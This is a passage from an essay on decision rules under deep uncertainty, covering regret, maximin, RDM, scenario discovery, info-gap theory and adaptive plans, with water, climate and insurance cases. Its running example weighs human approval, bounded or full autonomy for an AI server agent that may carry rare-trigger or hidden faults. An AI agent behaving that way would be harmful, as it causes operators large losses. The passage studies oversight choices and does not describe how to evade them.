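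However, Parmigiani argued in 1992 that someone who follows minimax regret would refuse to pay anything for some relevant experiments. The firm, for example, would pay nothing for a perfect test for rare triggers that reveals nothing about hidden faults, because BOUNDED has its largest regret in HIDDEN FAULT and the test leaves that regret at 6. If the firm instead minimised expected loss using the more optimistic engineer's guess, the test would be worth 440,000 dollars a year. Sadler (2015) re-examined Parmigiani's criticism and found minimax regret more resilient to it, but the problem still arises in the firm's simple case.

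### When a new option changes the ranking

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out that a policy's regret depends on all the other policies on offer. Adding a policy can therefore reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose the firm considers a fourth policy, AUDIT, which leaves the agent switched off and pays 5 million dollars for an investigation. If the investigation finds a hidden fault, the vendor owes 8 million in compensation. AUDIT gives −5, −5 and 3, so the best result in HIDDEN FAULT rises from −2 to 3.

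| Regret | SOUND | RARE TRIGGER | HIDDEN FAULT | Largest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| APPROVAL | 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| BOUNDED | 2 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| FULL | 0 | 44 | 103 | 103 |
| AUDIT | 15 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Minimax regret now selects APPROVAL instead of BOUNDED, although neither policy's results have changed and the firm will not choose AUDIT. In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious defect. He felt that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others.

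Manski replies that Chernoff gave no argument beyond this feeling. He judges a violation of the axiom by whether it makes anyone worse off. When the rule selects a single policy, no other policy dominates it, so the firm never ends up with a policy that is plainly worse than an alternative. The reversal also makes some sense. With AUDIT available, the firm could profit from a hidden fault, so choosing BOUNDED means giving up more than before.

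That answers the charge of irrationality, but a manager who wanted APPROVAL could still get it by adding AUDIT to the list, knowing that nobody would pick it. A firm that uses minimax regret should agree on the list of policies before anyone calculates the regrets, and should check whether removing an unchosen policy would change the result.

### Weighing the best case against the worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that a chooser could look at both ends of each row. If β is the weight on the best result, between 0 and 1, the rule picks the policy with the highest value of

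$$\beta \max_s v(a,s) + (1-\beta)\min_s v(a,s)$$

With β = 0, this rule is maximin. The scores are 4β − 2 for APPROVAL, 16β − 8 for BOUNDED and 110β − 100 for FULL. BOUNDED scores higher than APPROVAL when β is above 0.5, and FULL scores higher than BOUNDED only when β is above about 0.98. So the firm would have to be extraordinarily optimistic to choose FULL, but people at the firm could easily disagree about whether to choose APPROVAL or BOUNDED.

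When nothing is known about probabilities, the reason to consider only the best and worst results in a row is that they stay the same however often someone divides a column. Averages can change. Treating the three scenarios as equally likely gives BOUNDED an average of 1.33 and APPROVAL 0.33. But suppose the firm divides HIDDEN FAULT into two columns with the same results, one for faults in storage and one for faults in the network. If all four columns are equally likely, BOUNDED averages −1 and APPROVAL −0.25, so the choice changes although the firm has learned nothing. Sunstein calls the assumption of equal probabilities "essentially arbitrary". Arrow and Hurwicz set out to characterise complete ignorance in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972). According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), their joint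 work refined an earlier result of Hurwicz's about rules that depend only on the best and worst cases.

The drawback is that a large change in the middle of a row doesn't affect the score. BOUNDED would score the same if it lost 7 million in RARE TRIGGER instead of earning 4 million.

Farber nevertheless thinks that such rules suit government. Officials who use them must decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how optimistic to be in balancing them. Politicians and the public can understand these questions, and the value judgments stay visible instead of being hidden in technical analysis. Farber also describes a version that adds the expected result of the better-understood cases in the middle, though it requires probabilities for them. Formal models have applied Hurwicz's rule to an AI of unknown alignment. The firm still can't determine from any of this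 what β should be. If two honest directors chose weights of 0.4 and 0.6, they would have no evidence with which to settle the disagreement.

### The worst case over a set of probabilities

The two-urn experiment was awkward for Savage's theory because most people prefer the urn with known proportions whichever colour wins. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) developed a theory that permits this preference. The usual independence axiom requires that anyone who prefers policy *f* to policy *g* also prefer a mixture of *f* and *h* to the same mixture of *g* and *h*, whatever *h* is. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when *h* gives the same result in every scenario, because an *h* whose results vary may hedge *g* better than it hedges *f*. They also assumed that people who are indifferent between two policies like a mixture of them at least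 as much as either one.

They proved that anyone who satisfies these and a few standard conditions chooses as if they had a set *C* of probability assignments and picked the policy whose lowest expected result over the set is highest:

$$\max_a \min_{\pi \in C} \sum_s \pi(s)\,v(a,s)$$

The results here are utilities, though the firm can again use dollars. If the set allows the unknown urn to be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent red, a 100-dollar bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of 40 dollars. The same bet on the known urn is worth 50 dollars, so it is consistent to prefer the known urn for both colours.

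For the firm, the set could run from the optimistic engineer's guess of 1 and 0.5 per cent to the pessimistic engineer's guess of 4 and 1 per cent. All three policies then have their lowest expected result at the pessimistic end. BOUNDED has the highest result there, 7.68 million, so the rule selects it. Statisticians also have a version that minimises the largest average regret over the set. It also selects BOUNDED, whose largest average regret is 2.0 million, compared with 2.7 million for FULL.

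Unlike maximin, this rule allows evidence about probabilities to change the decision. If tests showed that neither probability was above the optimistic engineer's figure, the firm would switch to FULL. The rule is the same as minimising expected loss when the set contains a single probability assignment, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible assignment.

It is hard to decide which probability assignments belong in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the set from a person's preferences, as Savage had derived a single probability, so the firm cannot use their theorem to choose which assignments to include. APPROVAL wins only if the set contains a probability above one third for HIDDEN FAULT. Including one engineer's estimate of 60 per cent would be enough, however many colleagues disagreed.

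### When the worst case should decide

The best-known philosophical defender of maximin didn't recommend it for every decision. John Rawls used it to argue for principles of justice and described it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. As Sunstein reports, Rawls named three:

- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
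- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to make the precautionary principle more precise. The principle holds that a serious enough threat justifies protective action before anyone can show how likely it is. Gardiner imagines one option that brings either 100 dollars or being shot, and another that brings either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. If we have no idea of the odds and don't much need the extra 50 dollars, it would be foolhardy to choose the first. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could stop a project by inventing a catastrophe. The firm could therefore delete HIDDEN FAULT once evidence from its tests made the scenario no longer credible. But someone has to judge when a threat is too unlikely to count, and Sunstein notes that this is already a rough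 judgment of probability.

Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met the conditions. Jon Elster argued similarly about nuclear power, for cases where the options' best outcomes are equally good. Sunstein considers the crop and nuclear power examples badly out of date, and takes this as a warning about applying the argument to particular technologies.

Sunstein argues that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and avoiding the worst case does not itself cause extremely large losses. Suppose one option gives between −5 and 10 and another gives between −6 and 15. Maximin prefers the first, but that choice is right only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, for instance if it is a matter of life and death. Checking these conditions doesn't require probabilities,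 but it does require knowing roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. In the hardest cases, where the catastrophe would be genuine and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable even if we end up taking too many.

Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool" when precautions are expensive, and notes that Sunstein had earlier also set out milder principles. The mildest only requires regulators to take unlikely catastrophes into account. Under a stronger one, they would buy a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, and its size would depend on its cost.

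Under these conditions, the firm has good reason to reject FULL. Choosing BOUNDED instead gives up at most $2 million a year and avoids possible losses of $40 million and $100 million. The firm doesn't have good reason to move from BOUNDED to APPROVAL, which saves $6 million in HIDDEN FAULT but gives up $6 million in SOUND and $3 million in RARE TRIGGER. Maximin selects APPROVAL in the original table, but the best arguments for maximin would support that choice only if a loss of $8 million would be ruinous or if BOUNDED could let through the $100 billion disaster.

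### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi objected that maximin bases the whole decision on a single outcome, however improbable. Kenneth Arrow and other economists similarly objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow the rule. In Sunstein's illustration, one option almost guarantees great wealth but has a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 per cent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin chooses the second because its worst outcome is slightly better, which seems absurd.

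Sunstein replies that the illustration includes probabilities, whereas maximin is for cases where nobody knows them. He concedes that the objection may work when we know that a probability is small but not exactly how small, such as between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent. This is a large concession because he also thinks that complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare in regulation.

The objection can also be made without probabilities. If BOUNDED earned 8 billion dollars in SOUND instead of 8 million, maximin would still select APPROVAL to save 6 million in HIDDEN FAULT. Rawls's condition about gains rules out this case, so the objection defeats maximin as a general rule but not the restricted version. Minimax regret handles the example better, because missing out on 8 billion would become by far the largest regret in the table.

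The restricted version faces the opposite complaint, that it is trivial, because we hardly need a theory to know that we should remove a possible catastrophe when doing so costs almost nothing. Sunstein takes this complaint seriously because most real disputes are about precautions that cost a lot. But the restricted rule does give the firm some guidance, since it excludes FULL, which is the best policy under the optimistic engineer's guess.

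### The cost of precaution

Removing the worst case can use up money that would do more good elsewhere. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards, some with a 90 per cent chance of doing extremely serious harm. Each is expensive to remove. Under maximin, the society pays to remove the catastrophes and may have nothing left for the harms that are almost certain. Precautions can also do harm directly. Avoiding every worst case in a pandemic might mean keeping people at home indefinitely, and banning genetically modified crops might deprive very poor people of cheap, nutritious food.

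At the server firm, a reviewer who has to approve thousands of routine restarts may stop reading the requests, and urgent security fixes may wait in the queue. If the firm leaves these dangers out of the table, APPROVAL will look safer than it is.

A defender of maximin can answer that the rule applies to every row, including the row for the precaution. If tired reviewers could bring APPROVAL's worst result down to −9 million, maximin would select BOUNDED. The advice to "avoid the worst case" goes wrong when people consider only the worst case of the new technology. This is a good answer to the claim that precautions carry their own risks, but not to the point about cost, because maximin still favors a precaution at any cost that leaves the worst result slightly better.

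Experiments on how people would distribute income suggest a compromise. Most participants chose the highest average income subject to a minimum for everyone, rather than the highest average alone or the principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. Sunstein thinks a similar rule is very plausible for precautions. The firm might refuse any policy that could lose more than 10 million dollars and then choose the policy with the best expected result from the rest. That policy is BOUNDED under either engineer's guess.

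## Seeking acceptable results across many futures

Setting a fixed limit on losses is a simple case of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. Robust satisficing means preferring the policy that meets the standard over the widest range of scenarios or probability assignments. If the server firm's standard is earning at least 3 million dollars a year, BOUNDED meets it in two of the three scenarios, FULL in one and APPROVAL in none.

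The firm could change this count by splitting HIDDEN FAULT into two columns, just as it could change an average. With thousands of columns, the count would still depend on how the firm divides the scenarios, but the firm could look for what the scenarios in which a policy fails have in common, which is more useful than counting them.

### Robust decision making, step by step

Researchers at RAND built robust decision making (RDM) around that question. In an ordinary analysis, experts predict the future and then work out the best policy for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe RDM as the same analysis run "backward". Analysts start with a policy, often the one already in place, and look for the futures in which it would fail. The procedure comes to six steps:

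1. Frame the problem. The people involved list the uncertainties, the levers (what they can change), the relations (a model that links the levers and uncertainties to results) and the measures of success.
2. Generate an ensemble, a large set of scenarios that combine different values of the uncertainties.
3. Run every policy in every scenario.
4. Find the conditions under which each policy fails.
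5. Show the trade-offs between the policies.
6. Revise the policies and repeat, until the people involved settle on one.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, began working through these steps with RAND's help in 2007. Its existing plan, from 2005, was to increase groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent, and did not account for climate change. The uncertainties included the future climate, the price of imported water and whether the agency would meet its recycling goals. The levers were investments such as recycling plants and the storage of surplus water for dry years. The relations came from a computer model of the region's water, and the main measure was cost, including the cost of shortages.

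Even a short list of uncertainties produces too many combinations to run. Six inputs with ten possible values each give a million, so analysts take a sample, often using Latin hypercube sampling. To draw 200 scenarios, the analyst cuts the range of each input into 200 slices and uses every slice once, in random combination with slices of the other inputs. This covers the whole range of each input with few runs. The RAND team ran the water plan in a sample of 200 cases.

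The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost was at least 20 per cent above the best estimate in the original plan. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. In most of these failures, three things happened together: rainfall fell by 10 per cent or more, the share of rain that seeped into the region's aquifers fell by 3 per cent or more, and climate change reduced imports by more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

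The team then compared revised plans. The agency chose one that added recycling and dry-year storage and that it would update as conditions changed. This plan failed in only 25 cases. Another plan with more additions failed in almost none but would have been harder to carry out. The comparison was rough because the team had no good cost figures for the additions and ranked the plans by how difficult they looked. Still, the agency learned that a drier climate alone would not make its plan fail, which it could not have learned from a single forecast.

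### Models as a way to explore assumptions

Analysts usually build models to make predictions. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, calls such models "consolidative" because they gather what people know into one package which, once validated, can stand in for the real world. In exploratory modelling, which the RAND researcher Steven Bankes set out in 1993, the analyst uses a model to work out what would follow from each set of assumptions, without treating any one set as correct. A model can be useful for this even if nobody trusts its forecasts.

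The debate in 2007 over renewing the US terrorism insurance programme shows the difference. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money. They could not represent uncertainty about what future Congresses would do, so they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND analysts instead varied 17 parameters over thousands of model runs. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above 40 billion dollars, about twice those of 11 September 2001, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. At almost any share above zero, the programme saved taxpayers money.

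Members only had to ask whether a future Congress would really pay nothing after an attack on that scale, without predicting how it would behave. Many people thought paying nothing was unrealistic. Congress renewed the programme, and Lempert and colleagues credit the analysis with a significant part in the debate, though this is RAND's account of its own work. The analysts still used probabilities. They took a commercial firm's estimates of the likelihood of attacks as their reference point and showed how far those estimates could be wrong before the answer changed.

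### Scenario discovery

Analysts usually use an algorithm for the fourth step because nobody can find the pattern in thousands of runs by eye. They call this scenario discovery, where a "scenario" is a group of similar runs. The most common algorithm is the patient rule induction method, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

The algorithm treats each run as a point in a space with one dimension for every uncertain input. It starts with a box that contains all the points. It tries cutting a thin slice from each side of the box, often about 5 per cent of the points, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining points. It then repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is called "patient" because the slices are thin, so a single bad cut does little damage.

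The result is a series of shrinking boxes, and the analyst has to choose one. Lempert lists three measures that help. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box. Density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Interpretability is whether people can understand the result, which usually means one or two boxes with two or three conditions each.

Suppose that a plan for a reservoir fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. The numbers here are invented.

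| Conditions that define the box | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| River flow below average | 500 | 190 | 95% | 38% |
| Flow below average, demand growing over 1% a year | 300 | 170 | 85% | 57% |
| Flow at least 10% below average, demand growing over 1.5% | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Flow at least 20% below average, demand growing over 2% | 60 | 58 | 29% | 97% |

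As the box shrinks, density rises and coverage falls. In the last box the plan nearly always fails, but 142 of the 200 failures lie outside it. Most analysts would probably choose the box in the fourth row, because its two conditions are easy to explain, the plan fails in five out of six runs that meet them, and those runs include three quarters of all failures.

The 83 per cent is a share of computer runs, not the probability that the plan will fail if those conditions occur, and it depends on how the analyst sampled the inputs. Coverage also counts every failure equally, however severe, and the 50 failures outside the fourth box could include the worst ones. An analyst can guard against this by redefining failure so that only disasters count and running the algorithm again. But if a severe failure turns up in only three or four runs, the algorithm has very little data to work with.

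The algorithm can also pick up conditions that matter only by chance. Lempert (2016), in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*, gives an example from work with Benjamin Bryant on a proposal for the United States to get a quarter of its energy from renewable sources by 2025. They ran 882 cases and looked for what the costliest tenth had in common. Four inputs defined the main group. Three easily passed a significance test, but the fourth, the cost of producing biofuel, had a significance level of 0.19, which most statisticians would reject. Yet when they repeated the search on random parts of the data, biofuel cost appeared 90 per cent of the time. Because the two checks disagreed, the analysts had to decide for themselves whether to keep biofuel cost.

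### Carbon taxes, subsidies or both

An early study illustrates the method most fully. In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should reduce greenhouse gas emissions by taxing carbon, subsidising low-emission energy, or both. Standard economics favours the tax, because a subsidy costs public money and a technology that people don't adopt under the right tax is probably not worth adopting. The exception is when early buyers benefit others, for instance by helping to bring the price down.

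The model was agent-based, meaning it simulated many separate decision-makers instead of one average one. Each simulated producer chose among high-emission energy (like coal), medium-emission energy (like natural gas), and low-emission energy (like renewables or new nuclear plants). Low-emission energy began at 19 dollars per gigajoule, compared with 9 and 8 dollars for the other two, but its cost could fall as more producers adopted it. Producers did not know how well it would work for them, and learned by asking others who had tried it. They also differed in how much they cared about cost and how much risk they would accept.

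The policies could change over time. The carbon tax started at 100 dollars a ton and rose by 5 per cent a year, but fell back to its starting level if the world economy stopped growing. The subsidy covered 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission energy. It ended permanently once that energy had half the market, or after 15 years if that energy had not reached a fifth of the market. The third policy combined the tax and the subsidy.

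The model had more than 40 parameters, and for many of them the data were too poor to support a probability distribution. Robalino and Lempert therefore searched for combinations of values consistent with existing knowledge. The model had to reproduce the energy market and emissions of 1995, and no technology could grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in less than 20 years, which is faster than any energy technology had grown before. The search produced 1,611 acceptable combinations. These constraints hardly narrowed the projected emissions for the following century, which ranged from about 1 billion to more than 30 billion tons of carbon a year.

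They could not examine every dimension at once, so they used a regression on the 1,611 combinations to find which parameters most affected whether low-emission energy would have more than 20 per cent of the market in 2045. They concentrated on four:

- how fast the cost of low-emission energy fell as more producers adopted it
- how many other producers each one learned from
- how averse the producers were to risk
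- how much their preferences differed

They added the damage from climate change to these, then ran the policies over a grid of values for the five parameters, holding all others at their averages. The regrets therefore come from this grid rather than from all 1,611 combinations. They measured regret in the world's total economic output from 1995 to 2045, discounted to present value.

The tax alone had the smallest regret under the conditions of the standard economic argument, where producers were much alike, learned little from one another and could not lower costs by adopting the technology. When differences among producers, learning and cost reductions were more than negligible, combining the tax with the subsidy did better and also made economic output less variable. The subsidy alone was never a good response.

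Differences between producers mattered because they created a group of willing early adopters, whom the subsidy could reach cheaply. When producers were only slightly averse to risk, the technology would have spread anyway, and the subsidy sped it up at little cost. When they were highly averse, a few bad early experiences could delay the technology for years, so an expensive subsidy was worth paying to get it started. When they were moderately averse, the tax alone did better.

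Robalino and Lempert then worked backward to the probabilities. They found that a person would have to put the odds that these effects were important at about 1 to 2, or one chance in three, before preferring the combination. A government that could not estimate the chance might still be confident that it was higher than that. The analysis was less helpful to the server firm, because its dividing line between BOUNDED and FULL fell between the two engineers' guesses. This sort of analysis helps most when few people would dispute which side of the line the true probability is on.

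Because the grid covered only part of the possibilities, they also used a computer to search the full range for counterexamples, examining about 5,000 points. Apart from the cases they already knew, the tax alone was the better policy only where there was no learning, where there was little learning and producers had identical preferences, or where the price of energy had no effect on economic growth. At some other points, the results varied too much from run to run to say which policy was better. A search like this can miss counterexamples, but it is a much harder test than most policy models undergo.

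The answer still depends on the model. An earlier version based damage on each year's emissions instead of the carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere, and its results were less favourable to the combination. The model also assumes that producers learn from one another by asking others at random. Robalino and Lempert admit that this is almost certainly a poor description of how producers learn, and that they had no real data to compare it with. They offer the study as general guidance and do not say how large a subsidy should be.

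### The Colorado River

The largest public decision to use these methods concerns the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in the United States and Mexico. In a study for the US Bureau of Reclamation, which operates the river's biggest dams, RAND analysts tested the existing management plan over 24,000 futures. They combined about 1,000 climate projections with several demand projections, and tracked 26 measures of success, including water deliveries, hydropower and recreation. Lempert reports that the river's average flow over fifty years and its flow in the driest eight years largely explained when the plan failed. In follow-up work, Evan Bloom at RAND looked for combinations of actions, such as conservation and new supplies, that would do better. He found some that worked in moderately dry conditions but failed in the futures he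 labelled "transformative".

The Bureau of Reclamation used a similar approach to compare replacements for the river's operating rules, which expire in 2026. According to an appendix to its draft environmental study, scientists do not agree on how to assign probabilities to future flows, so the agency used a method that does not require them. It examined how wide a range of conditions each set of rules could handle acceptably and which conditions made it fail.

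This time the ensemble had only 400 scenarios, each a year-by-year sequence of flows. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how the agency chose them. Half came from three collections used in full: 36 sequences based on flows since 1988, 64 based on climate models, and 100 that combined a long drying trend with larger swings between wet and dry years. An algorithm picked the other half from two larger collections, one of which reshuffled the years of a severe sixteenth-century drought. It described each sequence by 13 statistics, such as the flow in its driest five years, and at each step added the sequence least like those already in the set. This was meant to leave few gaps in the set rather than to match anyone's view of what was likely.

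Even so, the agency made some judgments about plausibility. It discarded 996 of 5,600 candidate sequences because it found their flows implausibly high. In about half of the final set, the average flow is below the post-1988 average of 13 million acre-feet a year, and in about a tenth it is below 11 million. (An acre-foot of water covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) If the agency had kept the wet sequences or included fewer dry ones, every policy would probably have looked safer.

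Castle, Fleck and colleagues, six outside specialists on the river, praised the draft analysis for its novel way of showing the public how different policies might perform when future flow is unknown. The final study also used 400 sequences, as Callihan (2026) notes in *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses*. It compared six alternatives, including taking no new action. The Bureau of Reclamation concludes in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) that there are several ways to balance deliveries against storage if conditions improve, but that even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs if conditions become critically dry. The preferred alternative allows annual cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet for Arizona, California and Nevada, which normally share 7.5 million.

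The seven states that share the river had not agreed on long-term rules after four years of talks. In August 2026 the Interior Department (2026) therefore adopted a ten-year framework under which it will set detailed rules for a few years at a time. The states had a shared model, a common set of simulated futures and a public website where anyone could design and test a policy. But their dispute was largely about who should give up water, which simulating more futures could not settle.

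### Lempert's case for the method

Lempert's main objection to basing a policy on a forecast is that opponents of the policy attack the forecast, and the parties may never discuss what to do. If they accept the forecast, they may become overconfident and choose a policy that fails when the future turns out differently. Lempert also draws on the psychologist Dan Kahan, whose surveys suggest that disagreements about values often turn into disagreements about facts. People with different politics give similar answers about which gas makes up most of the atmosphere, but not about whether human activity is warming the planet. Better forecasts may not help much to resolve such disputes.

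RDM lets the parties postpone the argument about which future is likely and look for a policy that all of them can accept. Lempert and colleagues report that the Inland Empire agency won support for its plan even from customers who doubted climate change. Those customers only had to believe that the plan would be affordable whether or not rainfall declined. Lempert also recounts that someone at a public meeting asked the head of planning at Southern California's largest water wholesaler whether he trusted the climate models. He replied that he had more faith in the wholesaler's plans for coping with surprises than in the models.

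The approach can extend to disagreements about values. Lempert describes a simulation of a town that must decide how much development to allow beside a clean lake when nobody knows how much pollution the lake can take. The analysts found good policies for three imagined groups of residents with different views about nature, equality and regulation, then calculated how much regret each group would feel under the policies that suited the others. Starting from these results, they found a compromise by adding a new kind of policy, steady regulation until development became cleaner.

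In the 2025 paper on the role of experts, Lempert applies the argument to a period in which some transformation of society is inevitable and both experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised. Lempert would have the experts use several models instead of one, expect to learn as they go, and work out solutions with the people affected. In a shorter essay, *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), Lempert says that we need experts more than ever because unaided intuition will fail us.

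The case for robust decision making is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from people who developed or used the method. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) lists more extensive evaluation of its effectiveness as remaining work. The Colorado talks suggest that the method does not reliably bring parties to agreement when one side's gain is another's loss.

A sceptic can also object that under RDM experts influence the result through the ensemble instead of the forecast. Someone has to choose which uncertainties to vary, how far to vary them and which model to use, and a policy that survives a million runs may fail for a reason that none of them included. Lempert accepts that the model will leave things out, and suggests using the tests to ask what else could make the policy fail. That is good practice, but it only helps if someone thinks of the missing causes.

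### Info-gap theory

A firm without a simulation model or the time to build one can use info-gap decision theory, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed from the 1980s onward. The chooser supplies only a best estimate of an uncertain quantity, a requirement that the result must meet, and a formula for how the result depends on that quantity. The chooser can then calculate how far the estimate can be wrong before the result falls below the requirement. The "gap" is the difference between what the chooser knows and what they would need to know to choose the best policy.

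Suppose the server firm considers only SOUND and HIDDEN FAULT, and estimates the probability of a hidden fault at 0.5 per cent. If the true probability is *q*, the expected results in millions of dollars are 2 − 4*q* for APPROVAL, 8 − 16*q* for BOUNDED and 10 − 110*q* for FULL. At the estimated probability, FULL has the highest expected result, at $9.45 million compared with $7.92 million for BOUNDED.

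Write *v*(*a*, *q*) for the expected result of policy *a*, *q̃* for the estimate and *r* for the requirement. The robustness of the policy is the largest error *h* that still leaves every possible result at or above the requirement:

$$\hat h(a,r) = \max\left\{h : \min_{|q-\tilde q|\le h} v(a,q) \ge r\right\}$$

If the firm requires 7 million dollars, BOUNDED meets the requirement as long as 8 − 16*q* is at least 7, so *q* can be as high as 6.25 per cent. For FULL, 10 − 110*q* must be at least 7, so *q* can be no higher than about 2.7 per cent. The true probability could be twelve times the estimate without BOUNDED falling short, but only about five times for FULL. APPROVAL cannot reach 7 million. Under info-gap theory, BOUNDED is the better choice, even though FULL has the better expected result if the estimate is right.

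The recommendation changes with the requirement. This table shows the highest fault probability at which each policy still meets it.

| Required result (millions) | APPROVAL | BOUNDED | FULL |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 | 100% | 62.5% | 10.9% |
| 7 | never meets it | 6.25% | 2.7% |
| 7.9 | never meets it | 0.6% | 1.9% |

BOUNDED and FULL tolerate the same fault probability, about 2.1 per cent, when the requirement is about 7.66 million. Above that, FULL is more robust, because BOUNDED's result can fall only slightly before it misses the requirement. If the firm only needs to avoid losing more than 2 million, APPROVAL is the most robust, since it meets that requirement however likely the fault is. Each of the three policies is the most robust for some requirement.

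Judging policies by whether they meet a requirement works well if the requirement comes from outside. A firm that needs 7 million to repay a loan has good reason to care about reaching that amount, and little reason to care whether it earns 8 or 9 million. Without such a reason, the choice of requirement largely determines which policy looks best, and directors who disagree about the policy can continue their disagreement by proposing different requirements.

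### Sniedovich's criticism

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has argued since the mid-2000s that info-gap theory is unsuited to the severe uncertainty for which its supporters recommend it. If the uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be little better than a guess. Yet the calculation works outward from that estimate, stops at the first value where the policy fails, and leaves out everything beyond that point.

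Two further policies can be compared using the same estimated fault probability of 0.5 per cent. The first misses the requirement only if the probability is between 1 and 2 per cent, while the second misses it at every probability above 3 per cent. Info-gap theory favours the second because it starts to fail further from the estimate, although the first meets the requirement across 99 per cent of the range. This preference makes sense if the estimate is sound, but if it is a guess, there is much less reason to care most about the values near it.

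Ben-Haim replies that the analysis is not confined to a small neighbourhood, because the error *h* has no fixed upper limit. But the analysis increases *h* only until the policy fails, so this does not answer Sniedovich's objection. A better defence is that analysts often have some reason for their estimate, and it is then sensible to ask how much error a plan can tolerate. Engineers do something similar when they ask how far the load on a bridge could exceed the expected load before the bridge fails.

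The criticism also matters less in the firm's example. Each policy's result falls steadily as the fault probability rises, so a policy that becomes unacceptable at one probability stays unacceptable at every higher one. The limits of 6.25 and 2.7 per cent would therefore be the same if the estimate were 0.1 or 2 per cent.

This changes when RARE TRIGGER is put back and there are two unknowns. Suppose the firm requires 7.8 million and measures errors as a percentage of each estimate. With the optimistic engineer's guesses of 1 per cent for a rare trigger and 0.5 per cent for a hidden fault, BOUNDED still meets the requirement if both probabilities rise by up to 67 per cent, and FULL does so up to 110 per cent, so FULL is more robust. If the estimates are instead 3 and 0.1 per cent, the limits are 47 per cent for BOUNDED and only 37 for FULL. The firm's choice of policy would therefore depend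 on the same guesses that were the original problem.

Sniedovich's other objection is that info-gap theory presents an old rule as a new one. Suppose that Nature, the opponent in Wald's game, may pick any probability within *h* of the estimate. The chooser scores *h* if the policy still meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The policy's robustness is then

$$\max_h \min_{|q-\tilde q|\le h} \phi(h,q), \qquad \phi(h,q) = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } v(a,q)\ge r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

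and choosing the most robust policy is an application of maximin, with tolerable error in place of money.

The algebra is correct as long as the policy meets the requirement at the estimate itself. Ben-Haim replies that the two methods differ in use, because ordinary maximin needs a worst case, which the chooser may not know, whereas info-gap theory needs a requirement. The two can also recommend different policies. With the firm's payoffs, maximin selects APPROVAL, while info-gap theory with a requirement of 7 million selects BOUNDED. So Sniedovich is right about the form of the rule, but the firm cannot choose a policy from the form alone. The calculation gives the firm two limits, 6.25 and 2.7 per cent. To decide whether 2.7 per cent is a comfortable margin, the firm still needs some idea of how likely hidden faults are.

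## Plans that change when warning signs appear

The firm may not have to settle today whether 2.7 per cent is a comfortable margin. It could start cautiously, watch the agent for a year and decide again. Many planners think such a sequence of revisable steps is the best response to deep uncertainty. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea to the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that governments should treat policies as experiments. David Collingridge applied it to technology in 1980. Because nobody knows the side effects of a technology still in development, he wanted people to monitor it closely and make decisions they could correct. Robust decision making often leads to this kind of plan too, as it did for the water agency in California.

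In an adaptive plan, the planners agree beforehand what they will watch, what would make them act and what they would then do, rather than just intending to change course if things go badly.

### Signposts, triggers and sell-by dates

A signpost is an observable fact, chosen in advance, that prompts a planned change of policy. Haasnoot and colleagues use "signpost" only for the quantity that planners track, and "trigger" for the value at which they act. The server firm could track the share of the agent's requests that reviewers reject, and act if it rises above 1 in 1,000.

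Their method combines two older ones. In adaptive policymaking, planners write a basic plan and then ask how it could fail. They reduce the likely harms at once and hedge against the uncertain ones. The firm might test its backups and put the agent on only a third of its servers. Planners also prepare a response to each trigger:

- A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, such as giving tired reviewers shorter shifts.
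- A corrective action adjusts the plan, such as moving from BOUNDED to APPROVAL.
- A capitalising action takes advantage of good news, such as moving to FULL.
- A reassessment reopens the whole plan because its main assumptions no longer hold.

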